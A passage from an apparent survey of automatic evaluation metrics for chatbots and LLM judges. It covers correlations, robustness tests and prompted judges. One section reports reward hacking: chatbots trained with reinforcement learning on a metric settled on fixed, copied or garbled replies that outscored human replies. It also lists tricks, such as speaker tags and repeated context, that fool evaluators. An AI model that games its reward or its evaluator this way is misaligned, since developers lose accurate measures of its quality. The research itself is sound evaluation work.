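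Conversely, a narrower range of quality lowers a metric's correlation even when the metric is just as accurate. If a metric's score is the true quality plus an error that varies just as much, its correlation with true quality is 0.71. If the replies then differ only half as much in quality and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.45. This may explain some of the low correlations for newer chatbots. *References Matter* finds generally lower correlations for summaries by large language models than for those by older systems, and Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that metrics identify poor systems better than they separate medium from good ones.

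Reporting correlations for more than one grouping of the outputs helps. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports the correlation over all translations, the average correlation among translations of the same sentence, and the share of pairs in which a metric scored the better translation higher. For chat, the second figure would be the average correlation among replies to the same context.

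### Ties and the choice of coefficient

Ties in human ratings can limit the correlation a metric reaches. If one person rates 100 replies from 1 to 5 and uses each rating 20 times, 950 of the 4,950 possible pairs of replies are tied. Most metrics give nearly every reply a different score, so even a metric that ordered every untied pair correctly would get a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and a Kendall's tau of 0.81, or 0.90 with tau-b, the common correction for ties. Averaging ratings from several people reduces the problem because fewer replies end up tied.

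*Ties Matter* (2023) proposes replacing tau with a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties. A pair counts as correct if the metric ranks the two items in the same order as people did, or gives them equal scores when people rated them equally. Metrics with continuous scores need a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie.

No coefficient suits every purpose. Gao and colleagues compared 12 correlation measures on six datasets. Pearson correlation over all outputs pooled performed best overall, while system-level grouping and Kendall's tau performed worst. But a few terrible replies can inflate a pooled Pearson correlation.

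### Human ratings that can be repeated

Ji and colleagues tried to make human ratings more dependable. Crowd workers chatted with a chatbot on a topic of their choice, sending at least ten messages, and then rated the conversation on seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", on a scale from 0 to 100. Each worker talked to five real chatbots and a sixth that gave random, garbled replies, but wasn't told which one that was. They discarded workers who didn't rate the sixth clearly lower than the others, which left 173 of 249. They also rescaled each worker's scores to remove differences in strictness.

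The overall scores of the ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 between two runs of the whole procedure. Single workers were much less consistent, with correlations between pairs of workers most often between 0.6 and 0.7, but averaging over many conversations removed most of the noise. The chatbots also differed a great deal in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Ji and colleagues then compared automatic metrics with these scores:

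| Metric | Pearson correlation over chatbots |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.883 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.799 |
| METEOR | −0.321 |
| USR | −0.230 |
| FED, larger model | 0.530 |
| FED, medium model | 0.590 |

The human scores are so repeatable that noise in them can't explain the negative correlations. BLEU and ROUGE-L ranked the chatbots in nearly the reverse of the human order. One likely reason is that the best-rated chatbots pick replies that people wrote, which may share few words with the reference, while the worst-rated ones generate bland text full of common words. Ten chatbots are still a small sample, so the interval around FED's correlation of 0.590 is wide, from −0.06 to 0.89. The study did not test BERTScore, BLEURT, DialogRPT or USL-H.

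### Looking beyond correlation

Mehri and colleagues, in their report on the 2021 NSF workshop, argue that correlation with human ratings may not be enough to judge a metric. Studies often use too few ratings and define only vaguely what is being measured. A low correlation may only mean that the metric and the raters were assessing different qualities, and the coefficient doesn't show why they differ. Mehri and colleagues concede that nobody had yet shown that correlations lead to wrong conclusions about which metric is better. Ratings from Narayanan's two groups of raters now provide some evidence that correlations can do so.

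The workshop's first alternative is to show people several replies to the same context, have them rank the replies, and check whether the metric produces the same ranking. People tend to be more consistent when they compare than when they give absolute ratings. Pairwise comparisons can also be used to rank whole chatbots, and the metric can be checked against that ranking. Another proposal is to build personalised metrics from individual preferences, since people's tastes differ.

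Another option is to measure the outcome of a conversation. Students can take a test before and after using a tutoring chatbot, and researchers can count how often users follow a recommendation system's advice. Such outcomes are more objective than ratings, but casual chat rarely has one as easy to measure. Researchers would again compare rankings or calculate a correlation to find out whether a metric predicts the outcome.

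The same report still lists strong correlation with human judgement first among the properties a metric should have. Correlation is also the easiest property to check, because the check requires only replies that people have already rated and works for metrics with different scales.

Some newer methods try to do without human ratings. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) has a language model damage good texts to varying degrees and tests whether metrics give the more damaged ones lower scores. For question answering, the resulting ranking of metrics often correlated above 0.9 with the ranking from human ratings, but the results for summarization and translation were more mixed. In chat, such a test would show whether a metric scores damaged replies lower, but not whether it gives a high score to a good reply that differs from the reference.

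*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) still uses human ratings, but compares how strongly the ratings and a metric's scores each support ranking one system above another. If the ratings strongly support chatbot A and the metric's scores support it only weakly, the metric gets partial credit.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measure how much human rating a metric can save. People rate two systems' outputs for a small set of inputs, and the metric scores those and a much larger set. With *y* for the difference between the two systems' human scores and *m* for the difference between their metric scores, the estimate is

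$$\bar{y}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar{m}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{m}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

The second term corrects for a rated set that happens to favour one system, and λ sets the size of the correction. For a fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is biased. On translation data, 95% intervals from one LLM-based metric alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined method contained it close to 95% of the time.

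When the unrated set is large, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human rating *y* and the metric score *m*. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.2 saves only 4%.

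## Fixed, scrambled and copied replies that score well

A metric's correlation with human ratings covers only the kinds of reply in the test. Those replies usually come from people or working chatbots, so few merely repeat the last message or have their words in random order. A metric can therefore agree well with people and still give such replies high scores. In their workshop report, Mehri and colleagues called this kind of robustness under-researched. They want metrics to score bad replies low and to score a paraphrase of a good reply about as high as the original.

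### Training a chatbot on the metric's score

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) searched for such replies automatically by further training Facebook's chatbot Blenderbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot replies to a dialogue context, the metric scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the metric is sound, the replies should improve.

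Deriu and colleagues studied six metrics: USR's masked-word score, its retrieval score and the two combined; MAUDE; BlenderLM, which scores replies with Blenderbot's language model; and ATT, a classifier that tells human replies from machine-written ones. They used each metric with three datasets (DailyDialog, PersonaChat and Empathetic Dialogues), ran each of the 18 combinations ten times and kept the run with the highest score.

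In 13 of the 18 cases, the chatbot settled on a fixed reply that ignored the context. In three it copied parts of the context, and in two it put words from the context into a fixed template. Most of the fixed replies were fluent and friendly, such as a question about the other person's hobbies, but for ATT on two datasets they were strings of punctuation and stray words, including swearwords. When the chatbot still varied its wording, the researchers tested its most frequent reply.

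The fixed reply outscored the original Blenderbot in all 13 cases and the average human reply in 12. These are the PersonaChat results, with each score's Spearman correlation with human ratings:

| Score | Correlation with people | Human replies | Reply found by training | Context copied whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, combined | 0.585 | 7.512 | 7.542 (partial copy) | 8.933 |
| USR, retrieval | 0.605 | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.925 |
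| USR, masked-word | 0.303 | 0.267 | 0.852 | 0.794 |
| MAUDE | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.898 |
| BlenderLM | 0.266 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| ATT | −0.099 | 0.0024 | 0.813 | 0.0001 |

(On the other two datasets, the paper prints almost the same scores for the human replies as for a chatbot that picks existing replies, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

Copying the context scored higher than the human replies on all three datasets under the combined USR score. Deriu and colleagues considered this score more resistant than the rest because the templates scored below human replies on two of the datasets. But the training had not produced the better strategy of copying, so failing to find bad replies that score well is weak evidence that a metric is robust.

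Their explanation is that the chatbot soon stopped trying new replies, which reinforcement learning has to keep doing. In one run, the average score rose from 0.78 to 0.92 while the share of identical replies rose from 0 to 94%. The explanation accounts for why the chatbot settled on one reply, but not why the metric scored that reply so highly.

USR's training helps explain why it scores copied replies highly. Its retrieval model was trained with only random turns as negative examples. A copy of the context is on topic, so the model never learned to score one low. Copying also raises the masked-word score, because the hidden word still appears in the context and is easy to predict. Since both parts of USR score copies too highly, combining them doesn't correct the error.

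A question about hobbies scores well because it is a plausible next turn in many PersonaChat conversations. A person reading ten of the chatbot's conversations would quickly notice that it always says the same thing, but each metric scores one reply at a time, so it cannot detect the repetition.

### Four kinds of bad reply

Tack, Kochmar and colleagues (2023), in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses*, used BERTScore and DialogRPT to rank systems in a contest to play the teacher in online English lessons. One team entered the same GPT-4 replies twice, the second time with a speaker label in front of each. Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, report that the label moved the entry up five places in a field of ten.

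They then tested several metrics on bad replies, and Vasselli and colleagues extended the test in 2025. The later version has four kinds:

- Speaker tags: the human reply with a label in front.
- Static replies: the same short phrase for every context, such as a greeting.
- Ungrammatical replies: the human reply with words or punctuation removed, repeated or reordered.
- Repeated context: the last message again, alone or in front of the human reply, or a repeated background fact.

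The contexts are 100 DailyDialog conversations from the ratings by Zhao and colleagues and 60 Topical-Chat conversations. Only Topical-Chat is "grounded", meaning that its speakers work supplied facts into their replies.

The failure rate is the share of cases in which the bad reply scores at least as high as the human one. Ties count as failures because a program choosing between the two might pick the bad one. The 2025 study left DialogRPT out of this test, but the 2024 study has its failure rates on DailyDialog:

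| Bad reply | DialogRPT | UniEval | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker tag (three versions) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.17–0.67 |
| "I don't know" | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus a question | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Words in random order | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Last message repeated | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Last message, then the human reply | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

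DialogRPT's training accounts for some of this. On Reddit, questions attract answers, so adding a question to "I don't know" nearly triples its failure rate. Most of the bad examples used to train the classifiers were presumably fluent, so little in training penalised scrambled words. Few of those examples would have started with a speaker tag, which probably explains the results for tags too. This doesn't explain why reversed words fail so much less often than shuffled ones, but scores are hard to predict for text unlike the training data.

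ADEM was insensitive to word order too, and far more training data doesn't cure the problem. In their DailyDialog++ study, Sai and colleagues altered relevant replies and counted how many a metric still accepted:

| Reply | DEB | BERT-RUBER, unreferenced half |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Random word order | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Reverse word order | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| Nouns only | 60.1% | 0.0% |
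| Some words replaced by synonyms | 81.2% | 91.1% |

DEB accepted most of the scrambled replies despite its huge Reddit training set, probably because none of its negative examples were scrambled. Both metrics did fairly well on the last row, where acceptance should stay high.

UniEval's weakness is replies that repeat the context, which Vasselli and Watanabe attribute to random negatives. In the 2025 test, its failure rate on these replies was 0.76 on DailyDialog and 0.04 on Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that copying is easier to detect in longer replies. Human replies average 22.9 tokens in Topical-Chat and 7.8 in DailyDialog. But length may not be the main reason for the difference, because UniEval's dialogue training data also came from Topical-Chat and the researchers had to rewrite its questions for DailyDialog.

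Some of the "failures" are debatable. In 19% of cases, GPT-4o scored a reply without punctuation at least as high as the original, but many people would do the same. USL-H's developers labelled replies without final punctuation as valid.

### Similar correlation, different robustness

The 2025 study's main finding is that two metrics can agree equally well with human ratings but differ widely in how often they give bad replies high scores. The table gives Kendall's tau with overall human ratings and the failure rate averaged over the four kinds of reply. The GPT and Mixtral rows show language models prompted to score a reply from 1 to 5.

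| Metric | DailyDialog, tau | DailyDialog, failures | Topical-Chat, tau | Topical-Chat, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.349 | 0.23 | 0.487 | 0.01 |
| Mixtral | 0.514 | 0.23 | 0.440 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.508 | 0.17 | 0.473 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.10 | 0.616 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 0.03 | 0.590 | 0.01 |

On Topical-Chat, UniEval and GPT-3.5 correlate with human judgement nearly equally well, but UniEval fails 1% of the time and GPT-3.5 fails 14% of the time. On DailyDialog, the weighted version of GPT-4o correlates slightly less well than the ordinary version but fails less than a third as often.

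In a similar case, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to judge replies using different kinds of negative examples, and the version that correlated better with human ratings was less robust to adversarial replies. Simple word changes, such as swapped names or added negations, raised the Spearman correlation from 0.313 to 0.388, but accuracy on the adversarial replies in DailyDialog++ stayed at about 77%. Having a language model fill gaps in on-topic sentences from the wrong conversation raised the correlation only to 0.361 but the accuracy to 87.5%.

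### What the remedies achieved

That gap-filling method also helps against copying, because some of its negative examples are damaged copies of turns from the context. Gupta and colleagues tested this on PersonaChat by having BERT pick the real reply from ten candidates. After training on random negatives, it succeeded 91.4% of the time when the other nine were random, and 82.0% when one of them was a turn from the context. The new negatives raised the second figure to 87.1% and lowered the first to 89.0%. (The paper's column labels appear to be swapped, and these figures assume so.)

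This kind of remedy works best against the faults that its designers thought of. ATT's developers also trained it against a chatbot that was being trained to fool it. ATT was the only metric in the 2022 study to score copied contexts below human replies on all three datasets. But a new round of reinforcement learning found gibberish that ATT scored at 0.813, while human replies averaged 0.0024. Deriu and colleagues concluded that there were "no known remedies".

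For prompted language models, weighting the score helps. The ordinary method takes the one number that the model outputs. The weighted method uses the probability *P* that the model assigns to each possible number *v*:

$$S = \sum_{v=1}^{5} P(v) \cdot v$$

A model might give the human reply a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and the bad reply a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 3. If it outputs the most likely score, both replies get a 4, which counts as a failure. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.3 and 3.7. On DailyDialog, weighting cut GPT-4o's failure rate for speaker tags from 0.27 to 0.03. Breaking ties at random would only have halved the rate, so the probabilities contain useful information. But on Topical-Chat, GPT-4o's correlation with ratings of how well a reply used the supplied fact fell from 0.533 to 0.132 with weighting.

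Researchers now run such tests on language-model judges. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes answers padded with repeated sentences, which are longer but strictly worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also makes changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as reformatting. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) keeps the answer the same and reverses the criterion, which should reverse the judge's verdict. On 1,000 health conversations, the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

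### Selecting or training on a score

These weaknesses may never matter to a developer who only measures a finished chatbot now and then, because ordinary chatbots rarely produce the replies that trigger them. Such replies become more common when developers use the metric to select the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring reply out of 100 will score about 3.5 above the mean. The reply is still good, with a true quality about 1.8 above the mean, but the other half of that margin is error.

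Picking replies with a flawed metric can still work if the candidates are sensible. Vasselli and colleagues, who won the 2023 contest, generated replies with GPT-3.5 and used DialogRPT to choose among them. Their entry also came first when human raters compared the top three. Nobody reported how the rejected candidates would have done, so DialogRPT may have contributed little.

Training on the score is riskier because it can push the chatbot towards replies that no sensible system would propose, and the metric may be badly wrong about those. In *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses*, Hicke, Masand and colleagues (2023), the team behind the duplicate entry, trained a small language model on an equal mix of BERTScore and DialogRPT's updown score. The model reached 0.89 on BERTScore and 0.71 on updown with validation data, but only 0.66 and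 0.34 on the test set, where GPT-4 scored 0.80 and 0.70. Hicke and colleagues write that the model learned to "hack the metrics". The results look more like overfitting, which they also suggest, since a trick that fooled the metrics on any conversation would have kept the test scores high. But a developer who had seen only the validation scores would have thought the training had worked.

BERTScore is also a poor reward because it can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. In one lesson from the same study, the reference was "plugged out". The correct answer, "disconnected", scored 0.90, while the opposite, "plugged in", scored 0.91.

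A developer who does train on a metric should therefore judge the result with a different measure, preferably human ratings. Some quick checks also help. Deriu and colleagues measured how often the chatbot gave the same reply, how varied its vocabulary was and how much it copied from the context. Simple thresholds on these measures correctly identified the chatbot's strategy in 13 of the 18 cases. In the other five, the chatbot gave a fixed reply, but not consistently enough to reach the threshold.

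## Asking a large language model to rate the reply

The robustness tests in the previous section included language models that return a score when given a written instruction. FED, an earlier method, gets its score from a language model without an instruction.

### FED and likely follow-ups

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) measure how likely DialoGPT is to answer a chatbot's reply with a particular remark. If "That is really interesting!" is a likely next message, the reply was probably interesting. Their metric, FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), has a set of such remarks for each of eighteen qualities, including relevance and likeability. It needs no reference reply and no training on human ratings.

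A successor called FULL, from *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022), uses one fixed set of *n* follow-ups. With *h* for the conversation so far, *r* for the reply and $f_i$ for a follow-up, it adds up the log-likelihoods *D*:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(h, r, f_i)$$

Suppose a 911 caller has reported a break-in, and one of the follow-ups is "I don't understand what you are saying." Its log-likelihood might be −14 after the reply "Was anything stolen?" and −9 after "I like pizza." The complaint is $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely after "I like pizza," which counts against that reply, whereas a likely compliment would count in its favour. A remark can be likely just because people say it often, so the sum is useful only for comparing replies.

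### Prompting for a score

Newer models can follow instructions, so a developer can ask one to rate a reply. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) uses a single prompt that lists several qualities, and the model rates them all in one call. This is cheaper than running a separate prompt for each quality.

A typical prompt contains the conversation, the reply, a scale and a definition of each quality. One prompt in *DRE* labels the speaker of each turn and requests an overall score from 0.0 to 5.0, without an explanation. The score should take into account naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (how far the reply rests on facts in the context).

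The simplest way to get the score is to read the number in the model's answer. G-Eval, another method from 2023, has the model work through the evaluation step by step and then weights each possible score by its probability, as Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoMetrics*. The weighted version of GPT-4o in the robustness tests got its scores the same way.

Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. A developer can then ask for the score many times and average the answers, but this is less precise. For example, if the model has a 70% chance of answering 4 and a 30% chance of answering 5, the weighted score is exactly 4.3, while the average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.1.

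### Old metrics and LLM judges on the same replies

*DRE* compared LLM judges with older metrics on its 1,800 rated replies. Its judges were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, each with two existing prompting methods, G-Eval and one by Chiang and Lee. GPT-4 had written many of the replies, so the study left it out of this comparison. These are some of the Spearman correlations with human ratings:

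| Method | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.356 |
| BERTScore | 0.381 | 0.412 | 0.485 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.668 |
| G-Eval, Claude 3 | 0.544 | 0.559 | 0.630 |
| Chiang and Lee, GPT-3.5 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.661 |
| Chiang and Lee, Claude 3 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| DRE's small model alone | 0.666 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
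| DRE, Claude 3 | 0.703 | 0.737 | 0.739 |

No metric that counts shared words reached a correlation of 0.4 with human judgement on any dataset, by either Pearson or Spearman. Of the 36 correlations for the two existing prompting methods, 21 were above 0.6. As with BERTScore, these figures are probably higher than they would be for a current chatbot's replies, because the test includes deliberately wrong replies.

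The judges also rejected many suitable replies. In a separate test on DailyDialog++, GPT-4 correctly rejected 97.4% of the adversarial replies but accepted only 80.4% of the suitable ones, and GPT-3.5 accepted only 59.4%. So the one-to-many problem remains even when the metric doesn't use a reference.

DRE tries to correct this with a small model of 66 million parameters, which learns to place suitable replies close to their context and adversarial ones far away. The small model produces a distance *d*, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a probability *p* that the reply is suitable. The judge sees both numbers in its prompt, and its score is then multiplied by a correction factor:

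$$\text{final score} = (1 - d + p) \times \text{judge's score}$$

If the judge gives two replies a 3 each, and the small model produces *d* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.7 for the first, that reply's final score is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. With *d* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.1, the second reply's final score is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

Most of the improvement comes from the multiplication. With Claude 3 on DailyDialog++, the judge alone had a correlation of 0.620. Including the two numbers in the prompt lowered it to 0.582, while multiplying by the factor without changing the prompt raised it to 0.698. Doing both gave 0.703.

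The small model alone also beat every judge that worked without it, but it had the advantage of training on suitable and adversarial replies from the same three datasets. In a fairer test, the small model trained only on DailyDialog++. DRE still did better than the judge alone on the other two datasets, but the gain varied. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the correlation rose from 0.617 to 0.675 on PersonaChat but only from 0.631 to 0.639 on Topical-Chat.

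### High agreement on FED, low agreement on satisfaction

Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025), in *ChatChecker*, had GPT-4o rate whole conversations from 1 to 5. Their prompt tells the model what to expect of an ordinary chatbot, because in early trials it gave scores that were too high. They compared its overall rating with human ratings from four datasets:

| Conversations | Number | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
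| FED, casual chat | 125 | 0.683 |
| MultiWOZ, tasks such as booking a hotel | 100 | 0.268 |
| SGD, similar tasks | 100 | 0.253 |
| JDDC, tasks in Chinese | 100 | 0.222 |

The ratings in the last three sets measure user satisfaction. With 100 conversations, the 95% interval around the lowest figure runs from about 0.03 to 0.40.

FED is probably the easier test because its conversations differ widely in quality. Mehri and Eskenazi report average overall ratings of 3.10 for conversations with Mitsuku, 4.11 for Meena and 4.60 for conversations between two people. In MultiWOZ, a person played the booking system, so probably few of the conversations are terrible.

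The FED ratings are also less noisy than most. Five people rated each conversation, and Mehri and Eskenazi discarded the rating furthest from the average if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest rating is always that far away unless all five agree, so this rule removes one rating whenever the raters disagree.

The correlation may also be high because GPT-4o was trained on the test data. The FED ratings have been public since 2020, and this version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. If its training data included the ratings, the correlation would partly reflect memorisation. The same concern applies to the USR and GRADE ratings and to any other public dataset older than the model used as the judge. Testing on newly collected conversations avoids this problem.

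### DSTC12: trained models and prompted models on new conversations

For the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge, DSTC12, undergraduates talked to six chatbots in late 2024, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral, for roughly 15 turns per conversation. They then rated their own conversations on ten qualities. This produced a test set of 120 conversations, according to the *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*. To encourage methods that need little computing power, the organisers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

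Elizabeth and colleagues entered both prompted language models and the regression models described earlier. The organisers' baseline was Llama 3 with a single prompt for all ten qualities. The table shows Spearman correlations averaged over the qualities. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Method | Validation, ignoring signs | Test, ignoring signs | Test, keeping signs |
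|---|---|---|---|
| Regression models | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Prompted models | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The official score ignores minus signs on correlations because some entrants might have reversed a scale. Ignoring them also rewards a metric that ranks conversations in the wrong order. On skill, for example, the prompted models' correlation of −0.22 raised their official average. If the signs are kept, the regression models do about as well as the baseline, so the contest is weak evidence that prompting is better than training.

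The regression model's results show how misleading a validation score can be. Its correlation dropped from 0.79 in validation to −0.10 for relevance, and from 0.79 to 0.08 for proactivity. The human ratings are the likely cause. Validation correlations were high only for relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity. These were also the only four qualities for which most ratings in the development data were between 6 and 10 on a scale of 0 to 100, perhaps because some raters had used a ten-point scale. A model could then predict the ratings by identifying which group of conversations it was given, without learning anything about relevance.

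The baseline's correlations with human ratings were highest for non-repetition (0.39) and overall quality (0.38), and slightly negative for trust and skill. Part of the problem was the prompt, which defined skill and talent in almost the same words. The human ratings were also noisy, with only one person rating each conversation.

All the automatic metrics favoured Mistral, which the students ranked significantly lower. The organisers think this probably explains much of the drop between validation and test. Collecting more conversations wouldn't correct such a consistent bias.

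### Ratings of different qualities move together

An LLM judge can rate any quality a developer describes, but its ratings of different qualities may not measure different things. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia language models of five sizes, before and after training on chat data. GPT-4 rated the models' replies on four qualities in one prompt: turn-taking, recognising the user's intention, connecting statements logically, and keeping track of what words such as "it" refer to. The Pearson correlations between the four ratings ranged from 0.90 to 0.99.

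Themis, an evaluator with 8 billion parameters, rated each quality separately, but its ratings still correlated with each other almost as strongly, at 0.83 to 0.93. Correlations between the two evaluators were lower. For instance, GPT-4's ratings of turn-taking correlated at about 0.65 with each of Themis's four ratings.

Chen and colleagues point out that the replies may really have improved in every respect at once. The smallest untrained models were bad at everything, and the largest trained ones were much better. Without human ratings of the same replies, we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from the judges. In another study, users' ratings of different qualities of their own chats correlated at only 0.38 to 0.80.

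That study, *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), offers a more direct test. GPT-4o, prompted in the style of LLM-Eval, rated how closely a chatbot's style matched the user's. In 46 conversations about Wikipedia topics, three outside raters had judged the same thing. These are the Spearman correlations between GPT-4o's style score and the human ratings:

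| Human rating | Outside raters | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Similar style | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Consistency | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Liking the conversation | 0.47 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o's style score was more closely related to how much the outside raters liked the conversation than to their style ratings. This suggests that GPT-4o was partly rating general quality. The evidence is limited because 46 conversations leave wide margins of error and the outside raters agreed poorly with each other.

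GPT-4o also agreed more with the outside raters than with the users. The outside raters' and users' ratings of how much they liked these conversations correlated at only 0.35, and at 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences. A judge that agrees well with outside raters may therefore still be a poor guide to what users like.

### Prompts, languages and cost

Small changes to the prompt can matter. Mayr and colleagues also used GPT-4o to detect breakdowns, which are turns that make a conversation hard to continue. Adding a list of error types to the prompt raised the share of breakdowns it found in English conversations from 73% to 82%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 74% to 72%. But GPT-4o was poor at identifying the type of error. In a Japanese dataset, it chose exactly the same error types as the annotators for only 18.8% of breakdowns.

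Elizabeth and colleagues varied both the model and the part of the conversation it was given, such as the full text, a summary or the last 40%. The correlations with human ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across models and 0.12 across parts of the conversation. The way a developer shortens a long chat can therefore matter as much as the choice of small model. Reporting the best of many combinations inflates the result, especially with fewer than 100 validation conversations.

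There is less evidence on how language affects a judge's accuracy. GPT-4o was 84% accurate in Japanese and 67% in English at detecting whether a turn was a breakdown, but the two sets contain different conversations, so the language may not be the reason for the gap. Still, good results in one language are weak evidence that a judge will be reliable in another.

The expense and running time depend on the model. *DRE* reports a cost of about 100 dollars for evaluation with GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. Running the judges locally avoids fees but takes time. On one graphics card, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, took a minute per reply, so each would need 30 hours to score all 1,800 replies. A version of DeepSeek-R1 took three minutes per reply, which would come to 90 hours. Older metrics need much less memory. The version of BLEURT in *AutoMetrics* needs about 2 GB of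 graphics memory, compared with 130 GB for the largest reward model there.

### Tests with newer chatbots

Newer test sets focus on the mistakes that recent chatbots still make. *Soda-Eval* has more than 120,000 assessments of single turns from 10,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. The conversations had recurring problems with coherence and common sense, which several open language models had difficulty detecting.

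GPT-4 produced the assessments in Soda-Eval, so a high score on it mainly shows that a judge's assessments match GPT-4's. If GPT-4 misses a type of mistake, a judge that detects it will score lower.

In MEDAL, Mendonça and colleagues had several language models generate conversations in different languages, playing both the user and the chatbot. GPT-4.1 then analysed the chatbots' performance, which differed noticeably between languages. People gave the final ratings, on conversations chosen with the help of this analysis. The strongest language models the researchers tested as judges, including models that reason before answering, could not reliably detect a lack of empathy, common sense or relevance.

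The failure on relevance is understandable because a current chatbot's irrelevant replies are probably still on topic, unlike the random turns that older metrics were trained to reject. MEDAL uses simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones, so it needs to be supplemented with tests such as DSTC12, where people held the conversations. The judges in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

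### Where older metrics are still useful

Ryan and colleagues built AutoMetrics, a system that uses older metrics alongside LLM judges. It starts with a description of the task and a small set of human ratings. A language model writes about 17 new judge prompts, which are added to a bank of 48 existing metrics. The system selects the 30 most promising candidates, then fits a regression to the human ratings and keeps the best five. About 80 ratings are enough, as adding more hardly improved the results.

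The bank includes BERTScore, BLEURT, BLEU and METEOR, but not DialogRPT or USL-H. Popularity largely determined the selection, so a metric's inclusion is better evidence of how often researchers use it than of how well it works. Four of the five main test tasks, including the chatbot task, had no reference texts, which BERTScore and BLEURT need.

For that task, people had rated how helpful chatbots' answers were. Kendall's tau with those ratings was 0.327 for the best existing metric, 0.334 for a judge using the language model Qwen3-32B and 0.342 for AutoMetrics. The existing metric was probably a reward model trained on similar data rather than one of the older dialogue metrics. On sentence simplification, which did have references, the best existing metric reached 0.246, the Qwen judge 0.294 and AutoMetrics 0.316.

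With few ratings, including the existing metrics can make the combination worse. In a development test on travel planning with 37 training examples, AutoMetrics reached 0.433 with the new judge prompts alone and 0.329 with the full bank. With so many metrics and so little data, some match the ratings by luck. AutoMetrics therefore leaves out the existing metrics by default when there are fewer than 80 ratings.

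An advantage of the older metrics is that their results are easy to reproduce. Anyone who knows the settings can download a fixed version of BERTScore or BLEURT and get the same scores years later. A company can change or withdraw a language model at any time, and a new model may need a new prompt. Ryan and colleagues found that judge prompts developed with one model worked less well with another.

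The older metrics cost little to run, so they are suitable for a first check of large numbers of replies. For example, a model trained to recognise mismatched replies can pick out likely failures for an LLM judge or a person to examine. The small model in DRE is of this type, and DRE's results suggest that such models can still help a much larger judge. This screening will find little, however, if the chatbot rarely gives irrelevant replies.
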